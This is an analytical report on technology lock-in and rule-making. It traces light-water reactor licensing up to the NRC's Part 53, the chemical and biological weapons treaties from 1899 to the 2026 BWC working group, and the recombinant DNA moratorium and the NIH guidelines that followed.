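By the end of 1960 the Navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building another 33. The two main suppliers, Westinghouse and General Electric, had finished or started eight power reactors in the United States and Europe. In 1963 General Electric announced a plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, at a fixed price, and agreed to bear any unforeseen costs. It promised electricity at 4 mills (0.4 cents) per kilowatt-hour, 60% below the costs the Atomic Energy Commission had quoted a year earlier. American utilities ordered 13 nuclear stations between 1962 and 1965.

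Cowan attributes what followed to increasing returns, meaning that a technology improves as more people use it. He cites an estimate that completing the first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing the second by a further 4%. Suppose a rival design's first plant would have cost 10% less than the first light-water plant. Once two light-water plants had been built, a utility would find the rival more expensive, although it might have been cheaper with the same experience.

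Expectations also drove much of the adoption of light-water reactors. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926. American subsidies in Europe applied only to types tested in the United States, which helped the two American suppliers in the European market. European and American utilities then took reassurance from each other's orders.

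### Whether a better design lost

Cowan calls light water inferior to its rivals, and he has some evidence, though early cost estimates did not settle the question. A 1954 summary of cost studies put electricity from a boiling-water reactor at 6.4 mills per kilowatt-hour, from a fast breeder (a reactor that makes more fissionable material than it uses) at 6.5, and from pressurised water at 6.8. A reactor with sodium coolant and a graphite moderator came last at 10.3. According to the summary, even that difference "may not be out of the margin of uncertainty", so nobody could have chosen confidently on cost. In operating records up to 1987, heavy-water reactors performed better than light-water ones. Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors, after a bad start, had looked more reliable than other types since the mid-1980s. The safety case against light water rests more on design. Gas-cooled cores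 heat up slowly, and some engineers were arguing in the 1980s for reactors that would stay safe without emergency pumps.

The trade magazine *Nuclear Engineering International* accepts Cowan's account. It says that gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate at first, and that factors outside the technology largely drove the choice of light-water reactors.

The main objection is that nobody can observe the comparison Cowan needs. He defines the superior technology as the one that would have produced the greatest net benefit if it had been the survivor, but neither heavy water nor gas received the Navy's money and the utilities' orders. The operating records are a poor substitute. Cowan acknowledges that his averages do not control for differences in regulation, and that light water looks much better when each country counts as one observation, mostly because of excellent results in Belgium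 and Sweden. Heavy water still comes out ahead, but one Canadian utility, Ontario Hydro, ran many of those reactors, and its management may deserve some of the credit.

The French and British governments were willing to pay for gas-cooled reactors, but both countries later switched to pressurised water reactors. They may have switched because the design was better, or because American orders had already made it cheaper. Cowan's theory predicts the second, but the decisions alone are consistent with either explanation.

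A leading technology can be worth backing even if it is inferior to its rivals. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) retells Cowan's case and then models a choice between two technologies whose harms nobody knows in advance. Spreading researchers across both makes a later switch easier, but concentrating them on the leader may improve it enough that its benefits exceed its harms even if the harms prove real. The model shows that neglect of the rivals is not in itself proof of a mistake, though it does not establish that light water was worth backing in this way.

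It seems safe to say that the Navy picked a reactor for a submarine before anyone could rank designs for power stations, and that its choice gave light water a long head start in a market with different needs. Cowan's broader claim that light water was inferior seems less secure.

### Light water in Parts 50 and 52

The Atomic Energy Commission issued its licensing rules, known as Part 50, in January 1956, almost two years before the Shippingport reactor opened. The original text was short and dealt mainly with procedure. The detailed requirements came later, when nearly all the applications were for light-water reactors.

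In 1971 the Commission adopted general design criteria as an appendix to Part 50. These set minimum requirements for water-cooled plants like those it had already approved, and serve only as guidance for other types. A 1973 appendix on testing containment buildings for leaks also covers water-cooled reactors. The 1974 rule on emergency cooling was more specific, applying to light-water reactors with uranium oxide pellets in tubes of Zircaloy, a zirconium alloy. It required that the tubes stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) after a loss of coolant.

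Rickover's programme developed Zircaloy for submarines, and engineers at Shippingport used the fuel described in that rule, uranium oxide pellets in Zircaloy tubes. An early research decision thus became a legal category. The regulator could instead have limited how much radioactive material might escape, whatever the fuel. The narrow rule was still sensible in 1974, because engineers had tested that fuel and could say at what temperature its tubes would fail.

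Part 50 requires a permit to build and then a licence to operate. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over licensing in 1975, added Part 52, which allows a combined licence for both. According to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), a law firm's summary, the requirements of both parts are mostly tailored to large light-water reactors.

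A developer of another reactor type therefore had more to do than a light-water applicant. If a rule covered only light-water reactors, as the emergency cooling rule did, the developer had to propose a substitute and persuade the NRC that it was safe enough. If a rule covered every reactor but made sense only for water-cooled ones, the developer had to request an exemption and show special circumstances, for example that the rule would not serve its purpose in that design. The emergency planning rules fall between these cases, since they set a standard zone extending about 10 miles around a plant but let the NRC choose another size for gas-cooled and small reactors.

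Even some light-water designs required the extra work. *Pathways for New Nuclear Development* (2025), the National Academies' record of a workshop, includes an account by Mark Shaver of NuScale, whose small reactor uses light water. He said the company had to work out the intention behind each rule and then how it applied to a small plant, which was slow and laborious.

Other designs remained legal. The Commission licensed Fort St. Vrain, a helium-cooled plant in Colorado that ran until 1989. In 2023 the NRC gave Kairos Power a permit under Part 50 for Hermes, a test reactor cooled by molten salt. Peter Hastings of Kairos told the workshop that investors needed to know such licences were possible, if sometimes difficult. The old rules made rival designs more expensive to license, but we cannot tell how many developers gave up for that reason. Utilities had settled on light water before most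 of the detailed rules existed, so the rules reinforced lock-in but cannot have started it.

### The 2019 Act and Part 53

The NRC knew about the problem long before it acted. In 1986 it issued a policy statement on "advanced" reactors, which then included some gas-cooled and liquid-metal designs. In 2006 it published an early notice about a broader set of rules. But American utilities had ordered hardly any new plants since the late 1970s, and without applicants the agency had little reason to rewrite the rules. After 2016, it first worked on guidance for licensing other designs under Parts 50 and 52.

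In the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, which the President signed on 14 January 2019, Congress ordered the NRC to write a "technology-inclusive" framework, meaning one with evaluation methods flexible enough for a variety of reactors. Using the framework would be optional. According to the NRC's *Issuance of a Federal Register Notice Requesting Comments on Proposed Rule*, the staff sent a draft to the commissioners in March 2023, the commissioners approved part of it a year later, and the NRC published the proposed rule in October 2024. The Act's deadline was the end of 2027 (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026).

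The NRC (2026) announced the final rule, Part 53, on 25 March 2026, calling it the first new set of regulations for initial reactor licensing since 1989 and the first major update to reactor licensing standards since 1956. According to the official summary in the NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), the rule took effect on 29 April 2026.

Under Part 53, an applicant relies much more on risk analysis, which estimates how likely various accidents are and how much harm each would do. The applicant must then show that the design meets the required level of safety, but has more freedom in how to do so. Security requirements vary with the hazard, and developers can complete licensing in stages. The NRC says applicants using Part 53 will no longer need exemptions from requirements written for light-water reactors. When it proposed the rule,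 the NRC estimated combined savings of $54 million to $68 million for the industry and the agency, assuming a single applicant.

The draft did not impress all the companies it was meant for. Hastings told the National Academies workshop that its burdens might be too high and that Kairos would prefer Parts 50 and 52. Marcus Nichol of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, thought the draft was fixable but not significantly better than the existing rules. Both spoke before the final version came out, and both represent companies that gain from lighter rules. But their reaction suggests another form of lock-in, in which a developer that has learned to get through an awkward process may prefer it to a better one that nobody has tried.

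Part 53 also leaves the old rules in place. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes it as an optional pathway alongside Parts 50 and 52. Part 53 came about 68 years after Shippingport first supplied electricity and seven years after the Act.

### International rules from 1978 to 1994

US rules bind only plants in the United States. For the rest of the world, the IAEA began publishing safety codes in 1978, separately from its safeguards. Governments could choose whether to adopt the codes, which covered the organisation of regulators, siting, design, operation and quality assurance.

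On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. It was moderated by graphite and cooled by ordinary water, a type the Soviet Union had not exported. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout before the Soviet government announced the accident. By the end of September, governments had adopted two conventions. One requires a country to notify others of an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other sets up a way to request and offer help. Negotiators could work this fast because the IAEA had published guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985, and the conventions turned much of that advice into law.

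Neither convention set rules for building or running a reactor. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments adopted in June 1994 and came into force in October 1996, came closer. Its members must license civil power plants, keep the regulator effectively separate from bodies that promote nuclear power, and improve unsafe plants or close them as soon as practicable. They must also report on their own performance and answer questions from other members at regular meetings. But the convention has no inspectors or penalties. Its preamble commits members to fundamental principles rather than detailed standards, and negotiators took most of those principles from a 1993 IAEA document.

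This sequence supports Rabitz, who uses nuclear power as a case of rules that harden in layers. Still, the duty to answer to other governments was new in substance as well as in legal force. The IAEA has also revised its detailed standards several times and now expects designers to plan for more severe accidents than the 1978 codes required, though governments may still decline to follow those standards.

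After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed a binding amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. It would have required new plants to be designed to limit long-term contamination, and owners of old plants to work towards the same aim. In February 2015 the convention's members dropped the amendment and adopted a declaration that cannot be enforced. Lock-in is a plausible reason, since countries with many old reactors faced large bills, but it is probably not the only one. Governments had also refused binding design standards in the 1950s, when there were hardly any plants to protect, because they wanted to keep control of their own industries.

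The choice of light water only slightly affected the international rules. The IAEA expects countries to use its current design standard mainly for water-cooled reactors. The Convention on Nuclear Safety covers any civil nuclear power plant on land, whatever its coolant, which was easy to do because it contains so little about design.

### Settlement in 1975 and 1996

The start date used here for civil reactors is December 1951, when an American test reactor in Idaho, cooled by a mixture of liquid sodium and potassium, first generated electricity and lit four bulbs. Another possible start date is the opening of Shippingport, the first commercial plant, although the government owned its reactor. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had already kept reactors largely in government hands, so Part 50 counts here as the first binding rule for plants that private firms could own.

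| Event | Date | Years from first electricity (1951) | Years from Shippingport (1957) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First binding licensing rules: Part 50 | January 1956 | 4 | 2 years before |
| United States settlement: NRC takes over | January 1975 | 23 | 17 |
| First binding international safety rule: notification of accidents | October 1986 | 35 | 29 |
| International settlement: Convention on Nuclear Safety in force | October 1996 | 45 | 39 |
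| Part 53 issued | March 2026 | 74 | 68 |

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replaced it in 1975. Under the definition used here, replacing an institution means the American rules cannot have settled before then. The strongest alternative is 1956, since the licences and Part 50 carried over to the new commission.

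Part 53 does not change the date, because it adds a licensing route without replacing the existing ones. That could change if developers abandon the older parts or the NRC rewrites them. The agency is preparing more rules under a presidential order on reactor licensing. *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles*, one of these rules, would add more routes for very small reactors built in large numbers. It was open for comment until 15 June 2026.

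## Chemical and biological weapons, banned in 1899, 1925, 1972 and 1993

The rule on poison gas came before the weapon, unlike American reactor rules, which described a machine that engineers had already built. At a peace conference in The Hague in July 1899, almost sixteen years before the first large gas attack, governments drew up the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*. Those that joined agreed not to use projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The declaration took effect in September 1900, according to the Dutch government's treaty record, Verdragenbank's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles*.

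The delegates in 1899 had to guess what a gas weapon would look like, and they banned only shells whose sole purpose was to spread gas. The ban did not cover gas released by other means, and a lawyer could argue that a shell that also scattered metal fragments was legal. The ban applied only between members, and it lapsed if a non-member joined the war. The United States did not join. Its naval delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, argued that new weapons might prove decisive without causing needless suffering. *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, an article on The Trench, a research site about chemical and biological disarmament, reports that defenders of gas were still using his reasoning in the 1920s.

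### Chlorine from cylinders at Ypres

On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened more than 5,700 cylinders of chlorine in their trenches, and the wind carried about 150 tons of gas into the Allied lines. By one count, the gas killed about 1,000 soldiers and injured 5,000. The 1899 ban covered projectiles, so releasing gas from cylinders arguably fell outside its wording, and *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons* describes the attack as a way round the ban. This legal defence was not strong, because a separate Hague rule prohibited poison and poisoned weapons in general.

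The declaration's wording probably did not determine how the Germans released the gas. Fritz Haber, the Berlin chemist who proposed chlorine, wanted to fire it in artillery shells, but the army wanted to save ammunition. The Germans had already tried tear gas shells on the Eastern Front that January. Later in the war both sides fired gas shells in great numbers, which was much harder to reconcile with the declaration. Better drafting in 1899 would have removed an excuse, but it is hard to believe it would have kept gas out of the war.

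Haber turned his research institute over to gas warfare. By September 1917 it employed about 1,500 people, some 150 of them scientists and engineers, and Britain and France had built up their own programmes. Haber's first choice of weapon was an industrial chemical that German firms already made in bulk. This link to peaceful industry caused most of the trouble for the diplomats who tried to ban gas after the war.

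### What the Geneva Protocol banned and left open

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to make or import poison gas, but the victors could not agree on a rule for themselves. In 1920 Britain raised the subject at the League of Nations, whose military advisers answered that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. The following year Lord Robert Cecil, one of the League's founders, suggested that scientists publish all their research on war gases, because he believed no army would bother with a weapon that everyone understood (Zanders, 2026, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*). Szilard later asked physicists to do the opposite. The League's assembly passed Cecil's idea to a commission.

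In 1922 a committee of experts at a naval conference in Washington also concluded that nobody could prohibit or supervise research into new gases. Limits on manufacture looked impracticable too, because several of the gases had large peacetime uses. The experts recommended protecting only cities and other groups of non-combatants. The American delegation overruled its own experts and secured a full ban on use, but the treaty containing it never came into force because France objected to its clauses on submarines.

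Diplomats met again in Geneva in May 1925, this time to regulate the arms trade, and the American delegate Theodore Burton proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. A technical committee consulted chemists and physiologists, whose answers appear in The Trench's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015). They said that everything chemical warfare required was in everyday industrial use, and a professor at Columbia University said that owners could convert a chemical factory to war production almost overnight. Countries without a chemical industry also objected that an export ban would leave them with no gas, while their industrial neighbours could make as much as they liked.

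By 1925, governments had no single point at which they could stop the production of chemical weapons. Chemists and manufacturers, with no thought of arms control, had spread the necessary skills and materials through medicine, farming and other industries. Diplomats saw no practical way to control the substances, so they banned the use of chemical weapons in war. A Polish proposal extended the ban to bacteria, although no army had yet used them openly.

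The Geneva Protocol, barely a page long, was signed on 17 June 1925 and came into force in February 1928. It prohibits the use in war of poisonous gases and bacteriological methods. Governments could still study, produce and stockpile these weapons, and the protocol didn't set up any body to investigate violations.

The 1925 protocol bound its members only "as between themselves". Zanders compares this to a contract, because once one side in a war broke the protocol, the other could reply in kind. Many governments spelled this out in reservations, formal statements that limit what a country accepts when it joins a treaty. They said they would stop observing the protocol if an enemy, or an enemy's ally, violated it. NTI, an American non-profit that works on weapons risks, points out that this made the protocol a promise not to use the weapons first. A government that reserved the right to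 retaliate also had a reason to keep a stockpile.

Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, when both countries belonged to the 1925 Geneva Protocol. Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s. The main armies in Europe did not use gas on the battlefield in the Second World War, but fear of retaliation explains their restraint at least as well as the law does. The United States did not join the protocol until 1975.

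Technical committees kept working on the problem of industrial chemicals after 1925. By the disarmament conference of 1932 to 1934 they had a solution, now known as the general purpose criterion. It classifies a substance as a weapon by its intended use, whatever its name or formula. The conference failed, but the 1972 and 1993 treaties both use the criterion.

### The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet programme

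Until the late 1960s, diplomats treated chemical and biological weapons as one subject. Britain then proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, expecting quicker agreement. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States without waiting for other countries. American field trials had suggested that germs could affect large areas, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had been telling officials that these weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and might give poorer countries a cheap means of mass killing.

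The Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The convention names no organisms and applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it covered engineered organisms without amendment. This proved useful within months, when biochemists at Stanford University described one of the first recombinant DNA molecules in October 1972.

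The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Soviet leaders expanded their weapons programme around the time the treaty opened for signature. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and senior member of the Academy of Sciences, had argued that the country was falling behind in molecular biology and that the new methods had military uses. He and his colleagues also saw weapons as a way to get money for the science. From about 1973, Biopreparat, which officially made medicines and vaccines, carried out much of the secret work. It and the military laboratories eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

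In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the plant but had no right to visit it. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

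Inspections might have exposed all this earlier. But Soviet governments refused on-site inspection in nearly every arms agreement before the late 1980s, so the alternative to a treaty without inspectors in 1972 was probably no treaty.

### Why the chemical treaty has inspectors

The talks on chemical weapons went on for two more decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in April 1997. Its permanent body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), is in The Hague.

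| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 1972 | 1993 |
| In force | 1975 | 1997 |
| Main bans | Development, production, stockpiling | The same, and use |
| Declarations | Annual exchange of information, which the treaty itself does not require | Compulsory, for weapons and many industrial plants |
| Inspections | None | Routine visits, and visits at another member's request |
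| Permanent staff | A small support unit | An organisation with its own inspectors |

Military value explains part of the difference. Generals had used gas and planned to use it again. Russia eventually declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States nearly 28,000, and neither would have destroyed its stocks without watching the other do the same. The United States had given up its biological weapons by 1972, so it had less to lose if that year's treaty failed. The OPCW confirmed in July 2023 that members had destroyed all their declared chemical weapons.

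Inspectors also have more to look at in a chemical programme. An army needs tonnes of chemical agents, plants to make them, equipment to fill munitions and depots to store them. Biological agents multiply, so a government can keep a tiny sample and grow more later. Its equipment may look much like a vaccine maker's, and an inspector who finds nothing has learned little. The Soviet case weakens this argument, though. Biopreparat had large sites with unusual equipment, and British and American experts who toured some of them in 1991 were convinced they had seen a weapons programme. Inspections would miss a small programme far more easily than one on the Soviet scale.

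The chemical and biological industries also differed in their attitudes to inspection. Chemical manufacturers were embarrassed that Western companies had supplied Iraq, and they preferred one set of international rules to a growing collection of national export controls. They took part in trial inspections and pressed negotiators to limit what inspectors could see, to protect trade secrets. Drug and biotechnology companies, whose most valuable property may be a strain of microbe or a way of growing it, were much more suspicious of inspectors.

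I find the difference in military value the most persuasive explanation for why the 1972 treaty banned biological but not chemical weapons, because that difference existed before anyone had consulted the drug companies. Industry's attitude mattered more in the 1990s, when governments tried to add a way to verify compliance with the biological treaty.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

After the Soviet revelations, members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. The group began work in 1995, and by spring 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete draft of about 200 pages. The protocol would have required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories and plants, created an organisation to visit some of them, and allowed any member to request an investigation of a suspected violation.

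In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and the whole approach behind it. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put defence work and commercial secrets at risk. That December the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the members suspended their review conference for a year.

The American objection had some technical basis, because visits to declared sites could not show what was happening at undeclared ones. Supporters of the protocol expected it to make cheating harder and to give governments a way to follow up suspicions, but never claimed that it would catch everything. The United States also had secrets to protect. In September 2001 journalists revealed secret biodefence projects, including a small germ plant that the Pentagon had built from commercial parts to test whether anyone would detect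 it.

The others might not have agreed even if the Americans had stayed. Iran and several developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen Western export controls. Russia wanted it to define banned agents and specify quantities, which other governments feared would weaken the general ban.

### Lists of known agents and a clause for the rest

The chemical treaty shows the influence of earlier research more clearly than the biological one. It defines a chemical weapon by purpose, much as the League's experts had suggested. Any toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against gas, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. This definition establishes what is illegal but not which factories inspectors should visit, so the negotiators added three lists of chemicals, called schedules.

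Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no use except as weapons, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in large quantities. Phosgene, a chemical weapon in the First World War that manufacturers now use to make plastics, is in Schedule 3. Governments must report more about chemicals in the stricter schedules and can expect more frequent inspections.

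The lists closely follow the history of the weapons. They include mustard gas from the First World War and the nerve agents that came from German insecticide research in the 1930s. Chemists supplied the law's categories. Lawmakers could have relied on the purpose clause alone, but they chose lists because companies needed to know what to report.

Chlorine shows how the two parts work together. It is on none of the schedules because water companies and industry use it widely, but releasing it to harm people violates the treaty. OPCW investigators concluded in 2023 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had dropped cylinders of chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Lawyers might have debated whether a falling cylinder was a projectile under the 1899 wording, but the 1993 definition applies however the chemical is delivered.

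The weakness of lists became obvious with the Novichok agents, a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret in the 1970s and 1980s. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, revealed its existence in a Moscow newspaper in September 1992, the same month negotiators in Geneva finished the treaty. The treaty's schedules did not include the agents. For years governments showed little interest in adding them, which would have meant publishing details of their chemistry.

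In March 2018 attackers used one of these agents on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The purpose clause made the attack illegal even though the schedules did not list the agents, but countries did not have to declare them as scheduled chemicals. In November 2019 the treaty's members agreed to add several groups of them to Schedule 1, the first change to the schedules since the treaty began.

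The change took effect in June 2020. That August someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related nerve agent, and the OPCW found that the agent was not on the amended lists either.

### Dates for the two kinds of weapon

The start date for chemical weapons is April 1915, when the attack at Ypres showed the world that gas could break a defensive line. Biological weapons are harder to date because nearly all the work was secret. This report uses December 1949, when a Soviet court in Khabarovsk publicly tried Japanese officers who had taken part in spreading plague in China. This is a weak choice because many people in the West dismissed the trial as propaganda. A reasonable alternative is 1876, when Robert Koch showed that bacteria he had grown outside the body caused anthrax.

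| Event | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1915 | 1949 |
| First ban on use in force | 1900 (15 years before) | 1928 (21 years before) |
| First binding ban on development and production in force | 1997 (82 years after) | 1975 (26 years after) |
| Settlement | 1997 | 1975 |

The bans of 1899 and 1925 do not count as first binding rules under the definition used here, because they applied to governments at war and nobody could enforce them against a chemist or a factory. The Treaty of Versailles did restrict manufacture, but only in Germany. The 1972 and 1993 conventions also require their members to prevent people on their territory from developing the weapons.

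The rules settled when the 1972 and 1993 conventions came into force. Each convention replaced a promise not to use the weapons in war with a ban on possessing them, and later changes, including new entries in the chemical convention's schedules, have kept that ban. The move to a ban on possession fits Rabitz's account poorly because it changed the substance of the rules. Someone who considers the ban on use the most important rule might date the settlement for both kinds of weapon to 1928, when the Geneva Protocol came into force.

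The gap between 82 years for chemical weapons and 26 for biological weapons depends on the start date. Counted from Koch's experiment, biological weapons took 99 years, longer than chemical weapons. A better comparison starts in 1969, when the same committee in Geneva was discussing both. It finished the biological treaty, which had no inspectors, in about two years and the chemical treaty, which did, in about twenty-three.

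### The talks on the biological treaty in 2026

Members returned to verification in 2022, when a review conference set up a working group on seven topics, including compliance, scientific developments and international assistance (CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025)). By the end of the latest session on 21 August, delegates had agreed 93.5% of the draft report at least informally, according to Richard Guthrie, who reports on the talks from Geneva (CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026)). The draft would create one mechanism for reviewing science and technology and another for international assistance.

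The wording delegates were settling in August concerned what later discussions of verification might cover, and it would not create an inspectorate. The group could therefore succeed and still leave the treaty without a way to check on its members, and 1975 would remain the settlement date.

The UN's *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session* timetable lists the five remaining working days as 7–11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic in August but warned that the process could collapse without agreement. Guthrie doubts that many governments would then want to spend another four years on it after the next review conference, in 2027. Some delegates have privately begun to ask whether another forum would do better. Guthrie suggests using the Geneva Protocol of 1925 to investigate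 alleged attacks.

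## Recombinant DNA, from a moratorium by researchers to government rules

In October 1972, Stanford biochemists described a molecule that combined DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 with DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. Biochemists make such recombinant DNA by cutting DNA with enzymes and using another enzyme to seal a foreign piece into place. If the result includes a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosome, a bacterium can take up the recombinant DNA and pass the foreign gene to its descendants. Biologists could then study a single animal gene in isolation, or have bacteria make a human protein such as insulin.

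The usual host was *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and Paul Berg, who led the Stanford group, had planned to put his molecule into *E. coli*. If such bacteria escaped and settled in people's intestines, they might spread cancer. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) lists other worries from the time, including drug-resistant microbes, new plant diseases and gut bacteria that could digest cellulose. Nobody could say how likely any of this was, because there had been no accident to learn from and most molecular biologists knew little about how infections spread.

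### From one deferred experiment to a moratorium

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a student of Berg's, described the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory near New York. Robert Pollack, who studied tumour viruses there, telephoned Berg to object. Berg was annoyed, according to Grace, but he consulted colleagues and put the step involving *E. coli* on hold. He was still discussing the hazards that summer at a school in Sicily, where about eighty people argued over beer until midnight, as *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts. His group later made the molecule in a test tube but did not put it into bacteria.

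In 1971 very few laboratories could have done the experiment, so Berg's decision had a large effect. That changed in June 1973, when Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, told the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids about a much easier method, developed with Stanley Cohen of Stanford, for joining DNA from any two organisms. The biologists at the meeting voted to send the National Academy of Sciences a letter asking it to study the risks. By a much smaller margin, they also voted to publish the letter.

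The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. In a letter published in *Science* on 26 July, the group asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment: giving bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance they did not already have, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The group also advised caution before putting other animal DNA into bacteria. Most work with recombinant DNA could continue. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

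Time's *DOOMSDAY* compared the appeal with the physicists' attempt to keep fission secret in 1939. The biologists had an easier task, since they asked colleagues only to postpone some experiments until a conference the following year. The method's inventors, Boyer and Cohen, signed the letter, as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* notes, and Cohen sent his plasmid only to researchers who promised not to do certain risky experiments with it. This gave him some control over how the method was used, although a capable laboratory could soon have made its own plasmid.

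### Four grades of precaution

In February 1975 about 140 scientists met for four days at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, along with some lawyers, officials and journalists. The scientists had to decide whether to end the moratorium, though they did not know how dangerous the experiments were. They chose to sort experiments into four grades by estimated hazard and to match each grade with precautions. They also concluded that a few experiments should not be attempted with existing facilities.

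The precautions were of two kinds. Physical containment keeps organisms in the laboratory with safety cabinets, filtered air and restricted entry. Biological containment uses bacteria and plasmids that can barely survive or spread outside the laboratory. Weakened bacteria offer some protection even if a researcher spills them, so scientists could do work that would otherwise have required a building few universities had.

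The hazard estimates rested on a rough assumption that DNA from a close relative of humans was more likely to carry a virus that could infect people, so it needed more containment. DNA from bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* needed little containment, since those combinations presumably occur in nature.

On 23 June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines that developed this scheme. They set four levels of laboratory, from P1 (an ordinary one with careful working practices) to P4 (a sealed one with airlocks and showers), and three levels of bacterium. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain. EK2 was a strain so weakened that no more than one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. EK3 was an EK2 strain whose weakness had been confirmed by further tests in animals.

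| Source of the DNA put into *E. coli* | Typical requirement in 1976 |
|---|---|
| Bacteria that naturally exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 and EK2 |
| Mammals other than primates | P3 and EK2 |
| Primates | P3 and EK3, or P4 and EK2 |

A biologist working with monkey DNA could therefore choose between a better-tested bacterium and a laboratory with stricter physical containment. The guidelines also banned some experiments, including any deliberate release of a recombinant organism into the environment.

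Researchers had supplied the categories for a binding rule, though the NIH had other options, such as judging each experiment separately or licensing laboratories. The scientists had also planned for the rules to change. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) reprints part of the organisers' statement, which called for more protection at first and for changes as methods improved and assessments of risk shifted. One part of the scheme was weaker than it looked because the disabled bacteria were hardier than their designers had believed.

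### Grants as a means of enforcement

The NIH issued binding rules sixteen months after the Asilomar conference, which is quick for a government. Berg's group had asked the NIH in 1974 to set up an advisory committee, and the committee first met the day after the conference closed. The NIH did not need a vote in Congress because it already paid for most of the research and could make the guidelines a condition of its grants. Universities had to set up committees to check the work.

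Grace thinks the cooperation of funding bodies was plausibly quite important, but notes that scientists had kept to the moratorium without the threat of losing funding. The field was small, its leaders supported the rules, and colleagues would have noticed a forbidden experiment when someone tried to publish it. Compliance with the guidelines was good but not perfect. In 1977 it emerged that a San Francisco team racing to copy the rat insulin gene had used a plasmid before the NIH certified it.

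The condition did not apply to companies spending their own money. Grace reports that they still followed the guidelines, and more rigorously than most universities, because they had more to lose and could afford the equipment.

### Cambridge and the bills in Congress

On the day the NIH published its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory. Some of Harvard's own biologists opposed the plan. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had long quarrelled with the university, asked why residents should bear a risk that scientists had assessed for themselves. In July the council halted the riskier work in the city for three months, a suspension it later extended, and appointed a review board made up mostly of nonscientists, including a nurse and a heating oil dealer.

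The board listened to both sides for months and in January 1977 recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra safeguards. In February the city passed an ordinance that made these recommendations binding on everyone in Cambridge, including companies, which no federal rule covered. The laypeople's decision seems no worse than that of the experts at Asilomar, since they accepted nearly all of the experts' scheme and closed its main gap.

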